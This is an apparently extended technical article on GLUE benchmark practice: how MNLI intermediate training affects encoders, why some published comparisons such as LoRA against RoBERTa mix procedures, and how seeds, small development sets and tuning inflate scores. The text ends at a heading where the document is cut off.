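The effect of MNLI initialization on a recent encoder's GLUE average can only be estimated from older results. If the encoder gained as much as BERT-Large did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MNLI would add a total of 13.5 points across the three tasks, or 1.7 points to an eight-task average. If it gained as little as MPNet, MNLI would add 0.2 points. Recent encoders are closer to MPNet than to BERT in how much text they were trained on, so the lower figure seems the better guess.

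## Why does training on MNLI first help, and when does it hurt?

Researchers have offered four explanations for the gain from MNLI. RTE is so close to MNLI that the model may simply be getting 393,000 extra examples of nearly the same task. The encoder may learn something more general, such as how to compare two sentences. It may learn to put the information needed for classification into the single vector passed to the classifier. Or fine-tuning on the small task may become more stable, so that fewer runs fail.

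Most of BERT's gain on RTE comes from the similarity between MNLI and RTE. On MRPC and STS-B, BERT can do about as well without MNLI if researchers fine-tune it more carefully. RoBERTa's gain on RTE is harder to explain, because some tasks that look nothing like RTE help it about as much as MNLI does.

### The same task, or any pair of sentences?

QQP has almost as many training pairs as MNLI and also requires comparing two sentences, but its labels mark paraphrase, not entailment. If practice at comparing sentences were enough to explain why training on MNLI first helps RTE, training on QQP first should help about as much.

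For BERT, the gain on RTE depends on which task the model is trained on first. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on one task and then on another, for every pairing of 33 tasks. When fine-tuned on RTE alone, the model scored 60.6%. Training on MNLI first raised this to 77.6%, as did training on SNLI, an older inference dataset. QQP raised it only to 61.7%, which is three more correct answers out of 277. QNLI, which recasts question answering as a kind of entailment, raised it to 70.4%.

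MRPC and STS-B benefit from training first on a wider range of tasks. Training on QQP first raised the MRPC F1 score from 84.0 to 87.7, and training on MNLI first raised it to 87.6. The STS-B score rose from 85.9 to 88.5 after QQP and to 87.0 after MNLI. These appear to be single runs, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence. For example, training on WNLI first raised the CoLA score from 51.0 to 54.5, but WNLI's 634 pronoun-resolution examples are unlikely to have taught the model enough grammar to explain that gain.

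Vu and colleagues also ran the experiments with only 1,000 training examples for the final task, averaging each result over 20 runs. Without training on another task first, the model reached a correlation of just 29.9 on STS-B. Training first on a single-sentence task, SST-2 or CoLA, left the correlation at about 30, but training first on any of the six sentence-pair tasks with more than 3,000 training examples raised it to between 67 and 71. Practice at comparing sentences clearly did help in this setting. The best of the six tasks was MRPC, which has about a hundredth as much data as MNLI.

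But a model that scores 29.9 has learned very little of the task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT on 1,000 STS-B examples with a corrected optimizer and no intermediate task, and it scored 84.7, or 88.0 after longer training. Much of the benefit of training on sentence-pair tasks first may have come from the extra training time.

In *Transfer Fine-Tuning*, Arase and Tsujii (2019) used no inference data. They trained the smaller BERT to recognize paraphrases in 4.1 million automatically collected sentence pairs and to match phrases within each pair. It then outperformed the larger BERT on the tasks of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so MNLI's labels aren't essential for those tasks. But the result doesn't show that general training in comparing sentences is enough, because recognizing paraphrases is almost exactly the MRPC task.

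### A better-prepared vector

GPT classifies from the vector at the last word piece, which its pretraining never used for classification. BERT's start-marker vector had some of this training, because BERT's pretraining included judging whether one passage followed another. Phang and colleagues suggested that an intermediate task gives GPT the training it lacked. This would explain why training to tell real sentences from scrambled ones helped GPT on RTE and harmed BERT. The text was not new to either model, so GPT probably gained from the training in classification.

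RoBERTa's pretraining left out the passage task. If Phang and colleagues are right, its start-marker vector should be as unprepared as GPT's, and tasks unrelated to RTE should help it too. Two large studies make it possible to check:

- Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, paired 11 intermediate tasks with 10 final tasks, using the larger RoBERTa and three runs per pair.
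- Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021), in *What to Pre-Train on?*, paired 42 intermediate tasks with 11 final ones, allowing at most 1,000 training examples for the final task. They used the smaller RoBERTa and trained only adapters, in this case small extra layers, leaving the pretrained weights fixed.

The table gives the change in RTE accuracy, in points, after each intermediate task. The BERT column comes from Vu and colleagues.

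| Intermediate task | What the model has to do | Smaller BERT | Smaller RoBERTa | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | inference in many genres | +17.0 | +17.9 | +3.1 |
| SciTail | inference about school science | +8.7 | +8.4 | +3.4 |
| QQP | match equivalent questions | +1.1 | +7.2 | −2.4 |
| SST-2 | judge a film review | −4.6 | +4.3 | +2.6 |
| Cosmos QA | answer questions about causes and effects in blog posts | | +13.7 | +5.1 |
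| HellaSwag | choose how a described event continues | | +11.3 | +4.8 |
| Social IQA | answer questions about social situations | | +12.8 | −4.3 |
| *RTE accuracy with no intermediate task* | | 60.6 | 65.6 | 83.5 |

Training first on SST-2, a set of film reviews unrelated to entailment, didn't help BERT on RTE, but it did help both versions of RoBERTa. For the larger version, the results from SST-2 and MNLI differ by half a point, or one or two answers on RTE's development set. Cosmos QA, with about 26,000 examples, helped the larger version more than MNLI did.

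Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that tasks requiring complex reasoning make the best intermediate tasks. Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, tested this by removing the need for reasoning from HellaSwag. Each HellaSwag example describes an event and offers four continuations, three of them written by a machine. Chang and Lu deleted the descriptions, so the model could only look for the human-written continuation. They also built a similar task by cutting Wikipedia sentences in half and having GPT-2, an early text generator, write three false endings for each.

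Chang and Lu trained the larger RoBERTa on each version and then on a range of final tasks, with 36 runs per pairing. Both stripped-down tasks helped about as broadly as HellaSwag itself, even on medical inference and questions about social situations. On RTE, 2,000 examples without descriptions were enough for a noticeable gain, which is very little data for learning a new language skill. The original HellaSwag may not teach much common sense either. A model trained on it scored 84.8%, and still scored 65.0% when they hid the descriptions, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

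Chang and Lu suspect that these tasks teach RoBERTa to summarize meaning in its start-marker vector, which makes the final classification easier. But not every true-or-false task has this effect. When they used CoLA as the intermediate task, the best score on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, fell by 3.8 points. A version of HellaSwag with the words of the false endings shuffled lowered it by 3.5 points. The model could solve both tasks using grammar or word order, so a useful intermediate task may need to involve the meaning of whole sentences, though Chang and Lu leave the full explanation open.

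### How much of the gain is stability?

Training on MNLI first prevents failed runs, which raises the average score even if the model learns nothing about the task. Knowing what else goes wrong in these runs, besides the missing correction in BERT's version of Adam, helps determine how much this matters.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* suggests that fine-tuning runs fail because of vanishing gradients. In failed runs on RTE, the gradients shrank almost to zero as they passed back from the head to the lower layers. Only the top of the network changed much, and the loss stayed at the level of random guessing.

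In the same study, runs on small training sets failed because the models got too few updates, though many researchers had blamed the size of the datasets. The researchers cut the training sets of CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 examples. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. When they repeated the same examples for as many updates as on the full dataset, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI, and only one of 25 failed on CoLA.

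The remedy is to restore the correction, keep the learning rate low (2 × 10⁻⁵), and train for 20 epochs instead of three. Over 25 seeds, this raised the larger BERT's average on RTE from 50.9 to 67.3, on MRPC from 84.0 to 90.3, and on CoLA from 45.6 to 62.1. The best runs improved much less; on MRPC, for example, the best F1 score rose from 91.2 to 91.7.

Improved stability cannot be the main reason MNLI helps RTE, because the smaller BERT gains too. The same study found no instability in that model, yet training on MNLI first raised its RTE accuracy by 10.5 points in the STILTs experiments and by 17.0 points in Vu and colleagues' experiments.

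Zhang and colleagues tried another remedy that needs no extra labels. They suspected that BERT's top layers were too specialized in predicting hidden words, so before fine-tuning they reset up to six of the 24 layers to random values, along with a small layer that processes the start-marker vector. The table adds the results to their comparison of starting points for the larger BERT. Each result is again an average of 20 runs.

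| Starting point and training | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 3 epochs | 69.5 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Pretrained with top layers reset, 3 epochs | 72.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 63.9 |
| Pretrained with top layers reset, longer training | 73.1 | 91.0 | 89.9 | 61.9 |
| MNLI, 3 epochs | 81.8 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 63.9 |

On RTE, MNLI initialization still scores 8.7 points above the best alternative in the table, which is about 70% of its 12.3-point gain. On MRPC, its lead is only 0.4 points. On STS-B, resetting layers and training for longer works better than MNLI initialization, and on CoLA, resetting layers works equally well.

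These results also suggest that a better-prepared vector can explain only part of BERT's gain from training on MNLI first. Discarding the top layers helps, which suggests that they are a poor starting point for classification, but it adds only three points on RTE. The rest of the gain seems to require inference data. The proportions may differ for RoBERTa, which was trained differently.

### What predicts a gain?

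A larger intermediate task does not always help more. Pruksachatkun and colleagues varied the amount of training data for five intermediate tasks and found no consistent effect. Vu and colleagues found that an intermediate task's size predicted its benefit fairly well when the final task had all its training data, but less well when the final task had 1,000 examples. With so little data, MRPC and STS-B were each the best preparation for the other, although MNLI is far larger than either.

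The type of task is a better guide. Poth and colleagues sorted their tasks into four types: classifying texts, choosing among several answers, finding an answer in a passage, and labeling individual words. Intermediate tasks helped more when they were of the same type as the final task, while those of a different type lowered the score, on average, for eight of the 11 final tasks.

How much reasoning a task seems to require is a less reliable guide to whether training on it first will help. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that training first on Cosmos QA raised the average score on their ten final tasks by 2.6 points, compared with 2.0 for HellaSwag and 0.7 for MNLI. But Social IQA, which also tests common sense, lowered the average by 7.9 points.

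Researchers have also tried to predict gains by turning each task into a vector and looking for similar vectors. Vu and colleagues did this by measuring how sensitive each task is to each of BERT's weights. After fine-tuning on a task with n examples, they computed, for each weight θ,

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ (∂ ln p(correct label) / ∂θ)²

One way to compare tasks is to compute the average squared gradient for each of the model's weights on each task. A large value means that small changes to the weight strongly affect the model's answers on that task, so two tasks with similar values probably rely on similar parts of the network. A simpler method ignores the labels and averages the vectors a model produces for the task's text.

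Poth and colleagues compared these methods by measuring how far each one's recommended intermediate task fell short of the best available. The table gives the average shortfall over 11 final tasks, as a percentage of the best possible score.

| How to choose the intermediate task | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| Largest training set | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| Similar sensitivity of weights | 3.5 | 18.2 |
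| Similar text, using the model's own vectors | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Similar text, using vectors from a sentence-comparison model | 3.1 | 4.5 |

Choosing the largest dataset was slightly worse than choosing at random. Sensitivity worked well for BERT but failed for RoBERTa, so a finding about one encoder may not hold for another. Comparing the text worked for both encoders. The sentence-comparison model had a small advantage because it had been trained on inference and similarity data that the study also used as tasks.

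### When does an intermediate task hurt?

Intermediate training is risky as a default. Of the 462 pairings of intermediate and target tasks that Poth and colleagues tried with RoBERTa, 53% raised the target score and 44% lowered it. Most of the intermediate tasks that lowered RTE accuracy involved labeling individual words. For example, a part-of-speech task lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 53.1%.

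CoLA is the GLUE task that intermediate training most often hurts. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that all 11 of their intermediate tasks lowered the CoLA score, MNLI by 1.1 points and Social IQA by 10.3.

MNLI training may lower CoLA scores because MNLI's labels depend on what the sentences mean, so the training does little to preserve the encoder's information about whether they are grammatical. But tasks that do involve grammar also lower CoLA scores. CCG tagging, one of the 11 tasks, assigns each word a detailed grammatical category, and training on it lowered the CoLA score by 6.9 points. Phang and colleagues' scrambled-sentence task, modeled partly on earlier work on CoLA, lowered the larger BERT's CoLA score from 62.1 to 52.4, a bigger drop than any of their other intermediate tasks caused. The same task raised the score of ELMo, a much weaker model, from 15.6 to 27.3.

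Forgetting explains this pattern better. BERT learns a good deal about acceptable English by predicting hidden words, and further training can overwrite some of it. ELMo had less of this knowledge to overwrite. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found related evidence when they tested their models on 25 diagnostic tasks. Three of these require the model to detect altered sentences, such as ones with two neighboring words swapped, which is close to RoBERTa's pretraining task. Models that did badly on those three also tended to do badly on the final tasks. The most harmful intermediate tasks lowered these diagnostic scores, while the helpful ones mostly left them unchanged.

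Some of the losses in that study probably come from failed training rather than forgetting. After training on QQP, the average score on part-of-speech tagging, one of the diagnostics, fell from 98.1 to below 1. A model that had only lost some knowledge of English could relearn such an easy task. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report that QQP and Social IQA led to more degenerate runs, and Poth and colleagues found that both tasks helped RTE. The negative figures for QQP and Social IQA in the RTE table are therefore weak evidence that these tasks teach the wrong skills.

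Overwriting does not explain every loss. Poth and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained adapters instead, yet training first on one word-labeling task cut the STS-B correlation from 87.4 to 39.1. STS-B training started from an adapter trained for a different task, and 1,000 examples may have been too few to retrain it.

The apparent effect of MNLI training on CoLA also depends on whether researchers report the best run or the average. Training on MNLI first lowered the larger BERT's best CoLA score in the STILTs experiments but slightly raised its average in those of Zhang and colleagues. Both results can be true if this training makes the runs more alike, so that fewer go badly and fewer go unusually well. With all of CoLA's training data and a corrected optimizer, there is little sign that it hurts on average, though the risk is greater when data is scarce.

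Training on MNLI first has no clear effect on SST-2, GLUE's other single-sentence task. The score rose by 1.6 points in Vu and colleagues' experiments and fell by 0.6 on the STILTs test set.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues propose reducing forgetting either by continuing to train the model to predict hidden words during the intermediate task or by limiting how far its weights can move. ModernELECTRA's developers do something similar to the second by mixing 10% of the pretrained weights back into the MNLI checkpoint.

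## When can two GLUE results be compared?

Two GLUE scores can be compared fairly if their setups differ only in one thing, such as the pretrained model or the fine-tuning method. Researchers often run only their own method and copy the other scores from older papers, which may have used a different starting checkpoint, metric or amount of tuning. Even a well-matched comparison can mislead on RTE or MRPC, because their development sets have only a few hundred examples and chance can affect the scores considerably.

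### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested their method on the smaller RoBERTa model. For each task they trained 0.3 million added weights, whereas full fine-tuning trains all 125 million. They ran LoRA themselves but copied the full fine-tuning scores from the RoBERTa paper. The averages in the last row come from the documentation they published with their code.

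| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.6 | 87.5 | −0.1 |
| SST-2 | 94.8 | 95.1 | +0.3 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 89.7 | −0.5 |
| CoLA | 63.6 | 63.4 | −0.2 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 93.3 | +0.5 |
| QQP | 91.9 | 90.8 | −1.1 |
| RTE | 78.7 | 86.6 | +7.9 |
| STS-B | 91.2 | 91.5 | +0.3 |
| Published average | 86.40 | 87.24 | +0.84 |

LoRA's higher average depends on RTE, where it scores 7.9 points more than full fine-tuning. That adds 7.9 / 8 = 0.99 points to LoRA's average, which is more than its whole lead. Over the other seven tasks, full fine-tuning is slightly ahead, by 87.44 to 87.33, though LoRA trains only a quarter of 1% as many weights.

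For RTE, MRPC and STS-B, Hu and colleagues started LoRA from their best MNLI checkpoint. They believed that the RoBERTa scores they copied from Liu and colleagues had the same advantage, since they refer to "a model already adapted to MNLI like the fine-tuning baseline." But Liu and colleagues say they fine-tuned RoBERTa for those development results "using only the training data for the corresponding task." They mention starting from MNLI only for their leaderboard entry.

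The 78.7 appears in an appendix table, where Liu and colleagues do not restate the procedure. However, the table's last row, for the larger RoBERTa, matches the development scores in their main results on all eight tasks, so the scores in both tables almost certainly come from the same procedure, with no MNLI training before RTE.

Other evidence supports this. In an undated forum post, *Replicating RoBERTa-base GLUE results*, a user reports reaching 77.98 on RTE from the plain pretrained model. The user was asking for help because the published scores seemed out of reach, but the RTE result was only two answers short of the published 78.7 (216 correct out of 277 instead of 218). Starting from an MNLI checkpoint would probably have raised the score well above 78.7. When Poth and colleagues trained adapters on the same RoBERTa model, it scored 83.5 on RTE after training on MNLI and then on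 only 1,000 RTE examples.

Hu and colleagues seem to have been mistaken about their baseline. Their table compares LoRA with MNLI's 392,702 labelled pairs to full fine-tuning without them. The 7.9-point gap on RTE therefore reflects both the method and the extra data, and is not evidence that LoRA beats full fine-tuning. The paper's more modest claim, that LoRA comes close to full fine-tuning with far fewer trained weights, is still supported. On the five tasks where neither method starts from an MNLI checkpoint, LoRA averages 86.0 and full fine-tuning 86.1.

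Hu and colleagues also tested DeBERTa XXL, which has 1.5 billion weights. In that comparison, the copied baseline and LoRA apparently both started from MNLI, and LoRA led on RTE by 1.0 point, or three answers. A model that already scores 93.9 has less room to improve, so this result does not show how large the gap would be for the smaller RoBERTa under equal conditions.

### LoRA without the MNLI start

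The LoRA paper includes a more restricted comparison, but only for the larger RoBERTa. Hu and colleagues wanted to compare LoRA with adapter layers like those Poth and colleagues trained. In earlier work on these layers, every task had started from the pretrained model, so Hu and colleagues reran LoRA that way.

| Method | Start for RTE, MRPC and STS-B | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | Average of eight tasks |
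|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning (copied) | pretrained | 86.6 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| LoRA | MNLI | 87.4 | 90.9 | 92.6 | 89.0 |
| LoRA, restricted | pretrained | 85.2 | 90.2 | 92.3 | 88.6 |
| Adapter layers, 3 million weights | pretrained | 83.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 88.4 |
| Adapter layers, 0.8 million weights | pretrained | 80.1 | 89.7 | 91.9 | 87.9 |

Without the MNLI checkpoint, LoRA goes from 0.1 points ahead of full fine-tuning to 0.3 points behind. Removing the checkpoint may not explain the whole change, because those runs also capped every input at 128 word pieces and used one batch size for all tasks. The remaining gap on RTE is four answers, which is too few to show that either method is better.

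The comparison with adapter layers is fairer, and LoRA comes out ahead. However, its lead over adapter layers with the same number of trainable weights depends heavily on RTE, which accounts for 5.1 of the 6.0 points LoRA gains in total across the eight tasks.

### The same mismatch in 2026

RoBERTa's 2019 scores are still used as a baseline. In the UltraBERT paper of October 2026, Park and colleagues started their own RTE, MRPC and STS-B runs from an MNLI checkpoint but copied RoBERTa's development scores. The smaller UltraBERT, with 152 million weights, averages 89.5, compared with 86.4 for the smaller RoBERTa. About half of that lead comes from RTE, where UltraBERT scores 91.0 and RoBERTa scores 78.7.

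UltraBERT would still be the better model without this advantage, because it leads by an average of 1.5 points on the five tasks that don't involve an MNLI start. The comparison with the *larger* RoBERTa is less secure:

| | Smaller UltraBERT | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 152 million | 355 million |
| Average of RTE, MRPC and STS-B | 92.6 | 90.0 |
| Average of the other five tasks | 87.6 | 88.3 |
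| Average of all eight | 89.5 | 88.9 |

UltraBERT's overall lead comes entirely from the three tasks on which it started from an MNLI checkpoint and RoBERTa did not. Readers cannot tell from these figures which model would lead if both had started from MNLI checkpoints. If doing so added two or three points to RoBERTa's RTE score, as it did in earlier experiments, that alone would remove about half of UltraBERT's lead.

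Park and colleagues' comparison with the Ettin encoders is much sounder. The Ettin scores also come from fine-tuning that started from an MNLI checkpoint. To check their procedure, Park and colleagues fine-tuned two of these encoders themselves and got averages within 0.2 points of the published ones. This check takes far less work than rerunning every baseline, and it would have exposed the problem with RoBERTa's RTE score.

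### One name, different procedures

Papers that report results for "LoRA on GLUE" can differ greatly in how long they train. *LoRA-GA²* (2026), which introduces a variant of LoRA, trains for one epoch on GLUE, following two earlier papers. Hu and colleagues trained the smaller RoBERTa on RTE for 80 epochs. Both used batches of 32, so on a training set of RTE's size, one epoch is 78 updates and 80 epochs are 6,240. A comparison after one epoch mainly measures how fast a method learns, and the result could change with longer training.

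Results can also be hard to compare because they use different metrics. The LoRA paper's table includes copied scores for BitFit, a method that trains only a network's bias terms. BitFit scores 92.7 on MRPC, two points above any other result for the smaller RoBERTa, and 84.0 on QQP, more than six points below any other. The table labels both scores as accuracy, but they look like F1, which is usually higher than accuracy on MRPC, where most pairs are equivalent, and lower on QQP, where most are not. If they are F1, BitFit's average of 85.2 is based on a different mix of metrics than the averages beside it.

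A smaller discrepancy affects LoRA's own MNLI score. Hu and colleagues' paper describes the 87.5 as accuracy over the matched and mismatched sets together, but their code documentation gives 87.5 for the matched set and 86.9 for the mismatched one. Using the combined accuracy would lower the eight-task average by about 0.04 points. If the baseline's 87.6 is also a combined score, LoRA would trail it on MNLI by 0.4 points instead of 0.1.

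### How precise is a development score?

A development set is a small sample of the examples that its creators could have collected. A different sample would give the same model a somewhat different score. For a model with accuracy p on n examples, the *standard error*, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For RTE at 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 277) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. Accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples could plausibly lie within about two standard errors of the score, from 75% to 85%. The table gives the same calculation for the other GLUE tasks that use accuracy. The accuracy levels used are typical of recent encoders, except for the 80% on RTE, which many of them now exceed.

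| Task | Development examples | Value of one answer, in points | Assumed accuracy | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 0.36 | 80% | 2.4 |
| MRPC | 408 | 0.25 | 90% | 1.5 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.11 | 95% | 0.7 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.02 | 94% | 0.3 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.01 | 88% | 0.3 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 0.002 | 92% | 0.1 |

These errors are divided by eight in the GLUE average, leaving 0.30 points from RTE and 0.19 from MRPC. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so these two tasks alone give the average a standard error of about 0.35 points, which is at least as large as many published leads.

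Running more seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run is evaluated on the same 277 examples. The hidden test set has 3,000 RTE examples, which lowers the standard error at 80% accuracy to 0.7 points.

When two models answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them is more precise than the separate errors suggest. It depends only on the questions that exactly one model gets right. Suppose that model A alone is right on 12 RTE examples and model B alone is right on 9. A leads by three answers, or 1.1 points. The standard error of that lead is

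√[12 + 9 − (12 − 9)² / 277] / 277 = 0.017

or 1.7 points, so the lead could easily be chance. To do this calculation, a researcher needs both models' answers to each question, which copied scores do not provide.

Without those answers, the two scores can be treated as independent, which usually overstates the error. For LoRA's 86.6 and the baseline's 78.7 on RTE, the standard error of the difference is then about 3.2 points. The 7.9-point gap is about 2.5 times as large, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Even so, the gap is weak evidence about the method if the two models had different starting points.

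### How much do random seeds matter?

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times, changing only the random seeds. One seed set the head's starting weights and the other set the order of the training examples. For RTE, MRPC and CoLA, they tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind, or 625 runs per task. For SST-2, they used 15 of each.

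The next table compares their best run with the better of two earlier published results for the same model. It also gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely the runs' scores spread around their average. MRPC scores are the average of accuracy and F1.

| | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published result | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.1 | 93.2 |
| Best run | 77.3 | 91.4 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
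| Standard deviation, all runs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Average standard deviation with the head's weights fixed | 6.6 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| Average standard deviation with the data order fixed | 6.7 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 0.2 |

On RTE, trying enough seeds produced a score 6.9 points above the published one, a difference of 19 answers. That is about half of the 13.4 points that BERT gained from MNLI in the STILTs experiments. The head's starting weights and the data order matter about equally, and fixing only one of them removes little of the variation.

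Much of this spread comes from degenerate runs, which are rare with a corrected Adam optimizer, so a current procedure should give more consistent results. Seeds still matter. Hu and colleagues reported a variation of 2.5 points on RTE over five seeds when they ran LoRA on the larger RoBERTa.

Seeds distort comparisons most when papers report their best run, because the best of many runs is higher than the best of a few. If F(s) is the probability that one run scores at most s, the probability that the best of k runs scores at most s is

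F(s)ᵏ

If a model's RTE scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of 5 runs will average 82.3, the best of 20 will average 83.7, and the best of 100 will average 85.0. Two groups could therefore publish scores nearly three points apart for the same model and settings if one reported the best of 5 runs and the other the best of 100. In Dodge and colleagues' experiments, the expected best score was still rising after hundreds of runs.

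Checking a run more often has a similar effect. Dodge and colleagues compared testing the model only at the end of training, after each epoch, and ten times per epoch. More frequent checks gave higher expected scores because the researcher can keep the best-scoring checkpoint. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend frequent checks, but a score from one check is not directly comparable with the best of thirty.

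They also found that some seeds did better than others, and that one set of starting weights for the head was the best on both RTE and CoLA. Their statistical tests overstate the evidence for this, because they compare the best of 25 seeds with the worst, and those two would usually differ "significantly" even if all the seeds were equally good. Only their smallest p-values, such as 0.000002 for the head's weights on MRPC, are much lower than chance would produce. Either way, a researcher who reuses a seed because it scored well is tuning one more setting.

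Dodge and colleagues point out that their best BERT run beat RoBERTa on MRPC, 91.4 to 90.9. That comparison probably also mixes two metrics. Hu and colleagues list RoBERTa's 90.9 as accuracy, whereas the BERT score averages accuracy with F1, and F1 is usually higher than accuracy on this task. The earlier BERT result in the table had an accuracy of 89.0 and an average of 90.7. A difference of that size would more than account for BERT's half-point lead.

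### Tuning on the development set

Most recent encoder papers report scores on the same development sets they use to choose their settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much this kind of choice inflates scores.

They merged the training and development sets of RTE, MRPC and CoLA, then repeatedly drew new training, validation and test sets from the merged data. For each draw, they fine-tuned a model with 30 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, warm-up, number of epochs and seed. They then chose two winners from the same 30 runs, the one with the highest validation score and the one with the highest test score. The inflation is the difference between the two winners' *test* scores:

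inflation = test score of the run chosen on the test set − test score of the run chosen on the validation set

This can't be negative, because the first run has the highest test score of all 30. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times for each of eight pretrained models, including the smaller BERT and RoBERTa. They used accuracy for all three tasks, although GLUE scores CoLA by Matthews correlation.

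| Task | Average inflation for each model, in points | Pairs of models that changed order when all eight were tuned on the test set | Models that overtook a rival when they alone were tuned on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 1.3 to 2.8 | 0 of 28 | 5 of 8 |
| MRPC | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1 of 28 | 5 of 8 |
| CoLA | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 8 |

When every model had the same advantage, the ranking hardly changed, and the best model stayed the same on all three tasks. Only two pairs of models swapped places, and they had been 0.3 and 0.14 points apart, much less than the variation between runs.

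It is still unfair to compare a score tuned on the test set with one tuned on separate data. When tuned on separate data, BERT scored 67.9 on RTE, behind ALBERT at 68.4 and XLNet at 68.5. When tuned on the test set, it scored 69.6, which would put it ahead of both if their scores stayed the same.

The stable rankings also depend on averaging over 30 splits of the data, whereas a GLUE paper has one development set. Within a single split, tuning every model on the test set changed the order of 2.5 of the 28 model pairs on RTE and 3.6 on MRPC, on average. Rankings from two different splits disagreed more, on 5.2 pairs on RTE and 7.2 on MRPC, even with proper tuning. So when two models have close scores, one small development set is weak evidence about which is better, however carefully researchers tune them.

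Scores in published GLUE comparisons may also be more inflated than those in these experiments. Published sweeps range from a handful of settings to 160 or more, while Fregonara and colleagues gave every model 30 attempts. Their RTE test sets had about 509 examples, nearly twice as many as GLUE's RTE development set, and choosing the best of many runs usually inflates scores more on a smaller set. They also used random search, which doesn't use earlier results to choose new settings. A researcher who adjusts settings after seeing each score could fit the development set more closely.

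Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the development set out of tuning. *A Single Linear Layer Yields Task-Adapted Low-Rank Matrices* (2024), another paper on a LoRA variant, trains on 90% of each training set, uses the other 10% to choose the learning rate and checkpoint, and reports results on GLUE's development set. For RTE, this leaves about 2,240 examples for training and 250 for choosing settings. The scores should be free of this inflation, but this puts them at a disadvantage against published scores that were tuned on the development set, so the baselines need to go through the same procedure.

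### What a paper needs to state

Readers can judge whether two GLUE results are comparable only if each paper gives these details, for copied baselines as well as for its own runs:

- the checkpoint from which each task starts, especially RTE, MRPC and STS-B;
- the tasks in the average, and whether they include WNLI;
- the metric for each task, such as accuracy or F1 for MRPC and QQP;
- the data used for training, for choosing settings and for the final score;
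- the number of settings tried, the length of training and the number of checks during each run;
- the number of seeds, and whether the score is an average, a median or the best run.

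## Have models passed people on GLUE?

By early July 2019, a little over fourteen months after GLUE's release, a model had passed the overall human average of 87.1. But human scores depend on procedure as much as model scores do, and these came from workers who had practised on only 20 examples of each task. Most of the models' current lead comes from three tasks on which better-trained people would probably have scored higher.

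### How the human scores were made

Nikita Nangia and Sam Bowman produced the human scores for *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers with no special expertise, who read short instructions for a task, answered 20 examples from its development set and checked their answers against the correct labels. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. The threshold was low because workers could change an answer after seeing the label, which made the practice scores a poor measure of ability. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for practice and $17 for the main work.

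Nangia and Bowman then drew 500 random examples from each test set (145 for WNLI) and had five workers label each one. They used the majority vote as the human answer, or the average rating for STS-B. The GLUE website cannot score part of a test set, so they sent these answers to the organisers privately.

The table compares people with the larger BERT, first on all the sampled or test examples and then only on those where all five workers agreed. Paired figures are accuracy and F1 for MRPC and QQP, Pearson and Spearman correlation for STS-B, and scores on the matched and mismatched sets for MNLI.

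| Task | People | BERT | People, unanimous examples | BERT, unanimous examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| MRPC | 80.8 / 86.3 | 85.4 / 89.3 | 90.2 / 93.6 | 88.9 / 92.7 |
| STS-B | 92.7 / 92.6 | 87.6 / 86.5 | 98.9 / 94.7 | 95.8 / 82.3 |
| QQP | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 89.4 / 74.1 | 92.5 / 78.0 |
| MNLI | 92.0 / 92.8 | 86.7 / 85.9 | 98.5 / 99.2 | 96.4 / 90.8 |
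| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| GLUE score | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

BERT trailed people by 6.6 points, and more than 90% of that gap came from RTE and WNLI, the two tasks with the least training data. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 84.9 and BERT 84.2.

BERT's small lead over people on QNLI is probably not real, because its score of 92.7 appears to come from the second release of the dataset, while the workers labelled examples from the first. Phang and colleagues recorded 91.1 for BERT on the first release, almost exactly the human score.

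### When models passed the average

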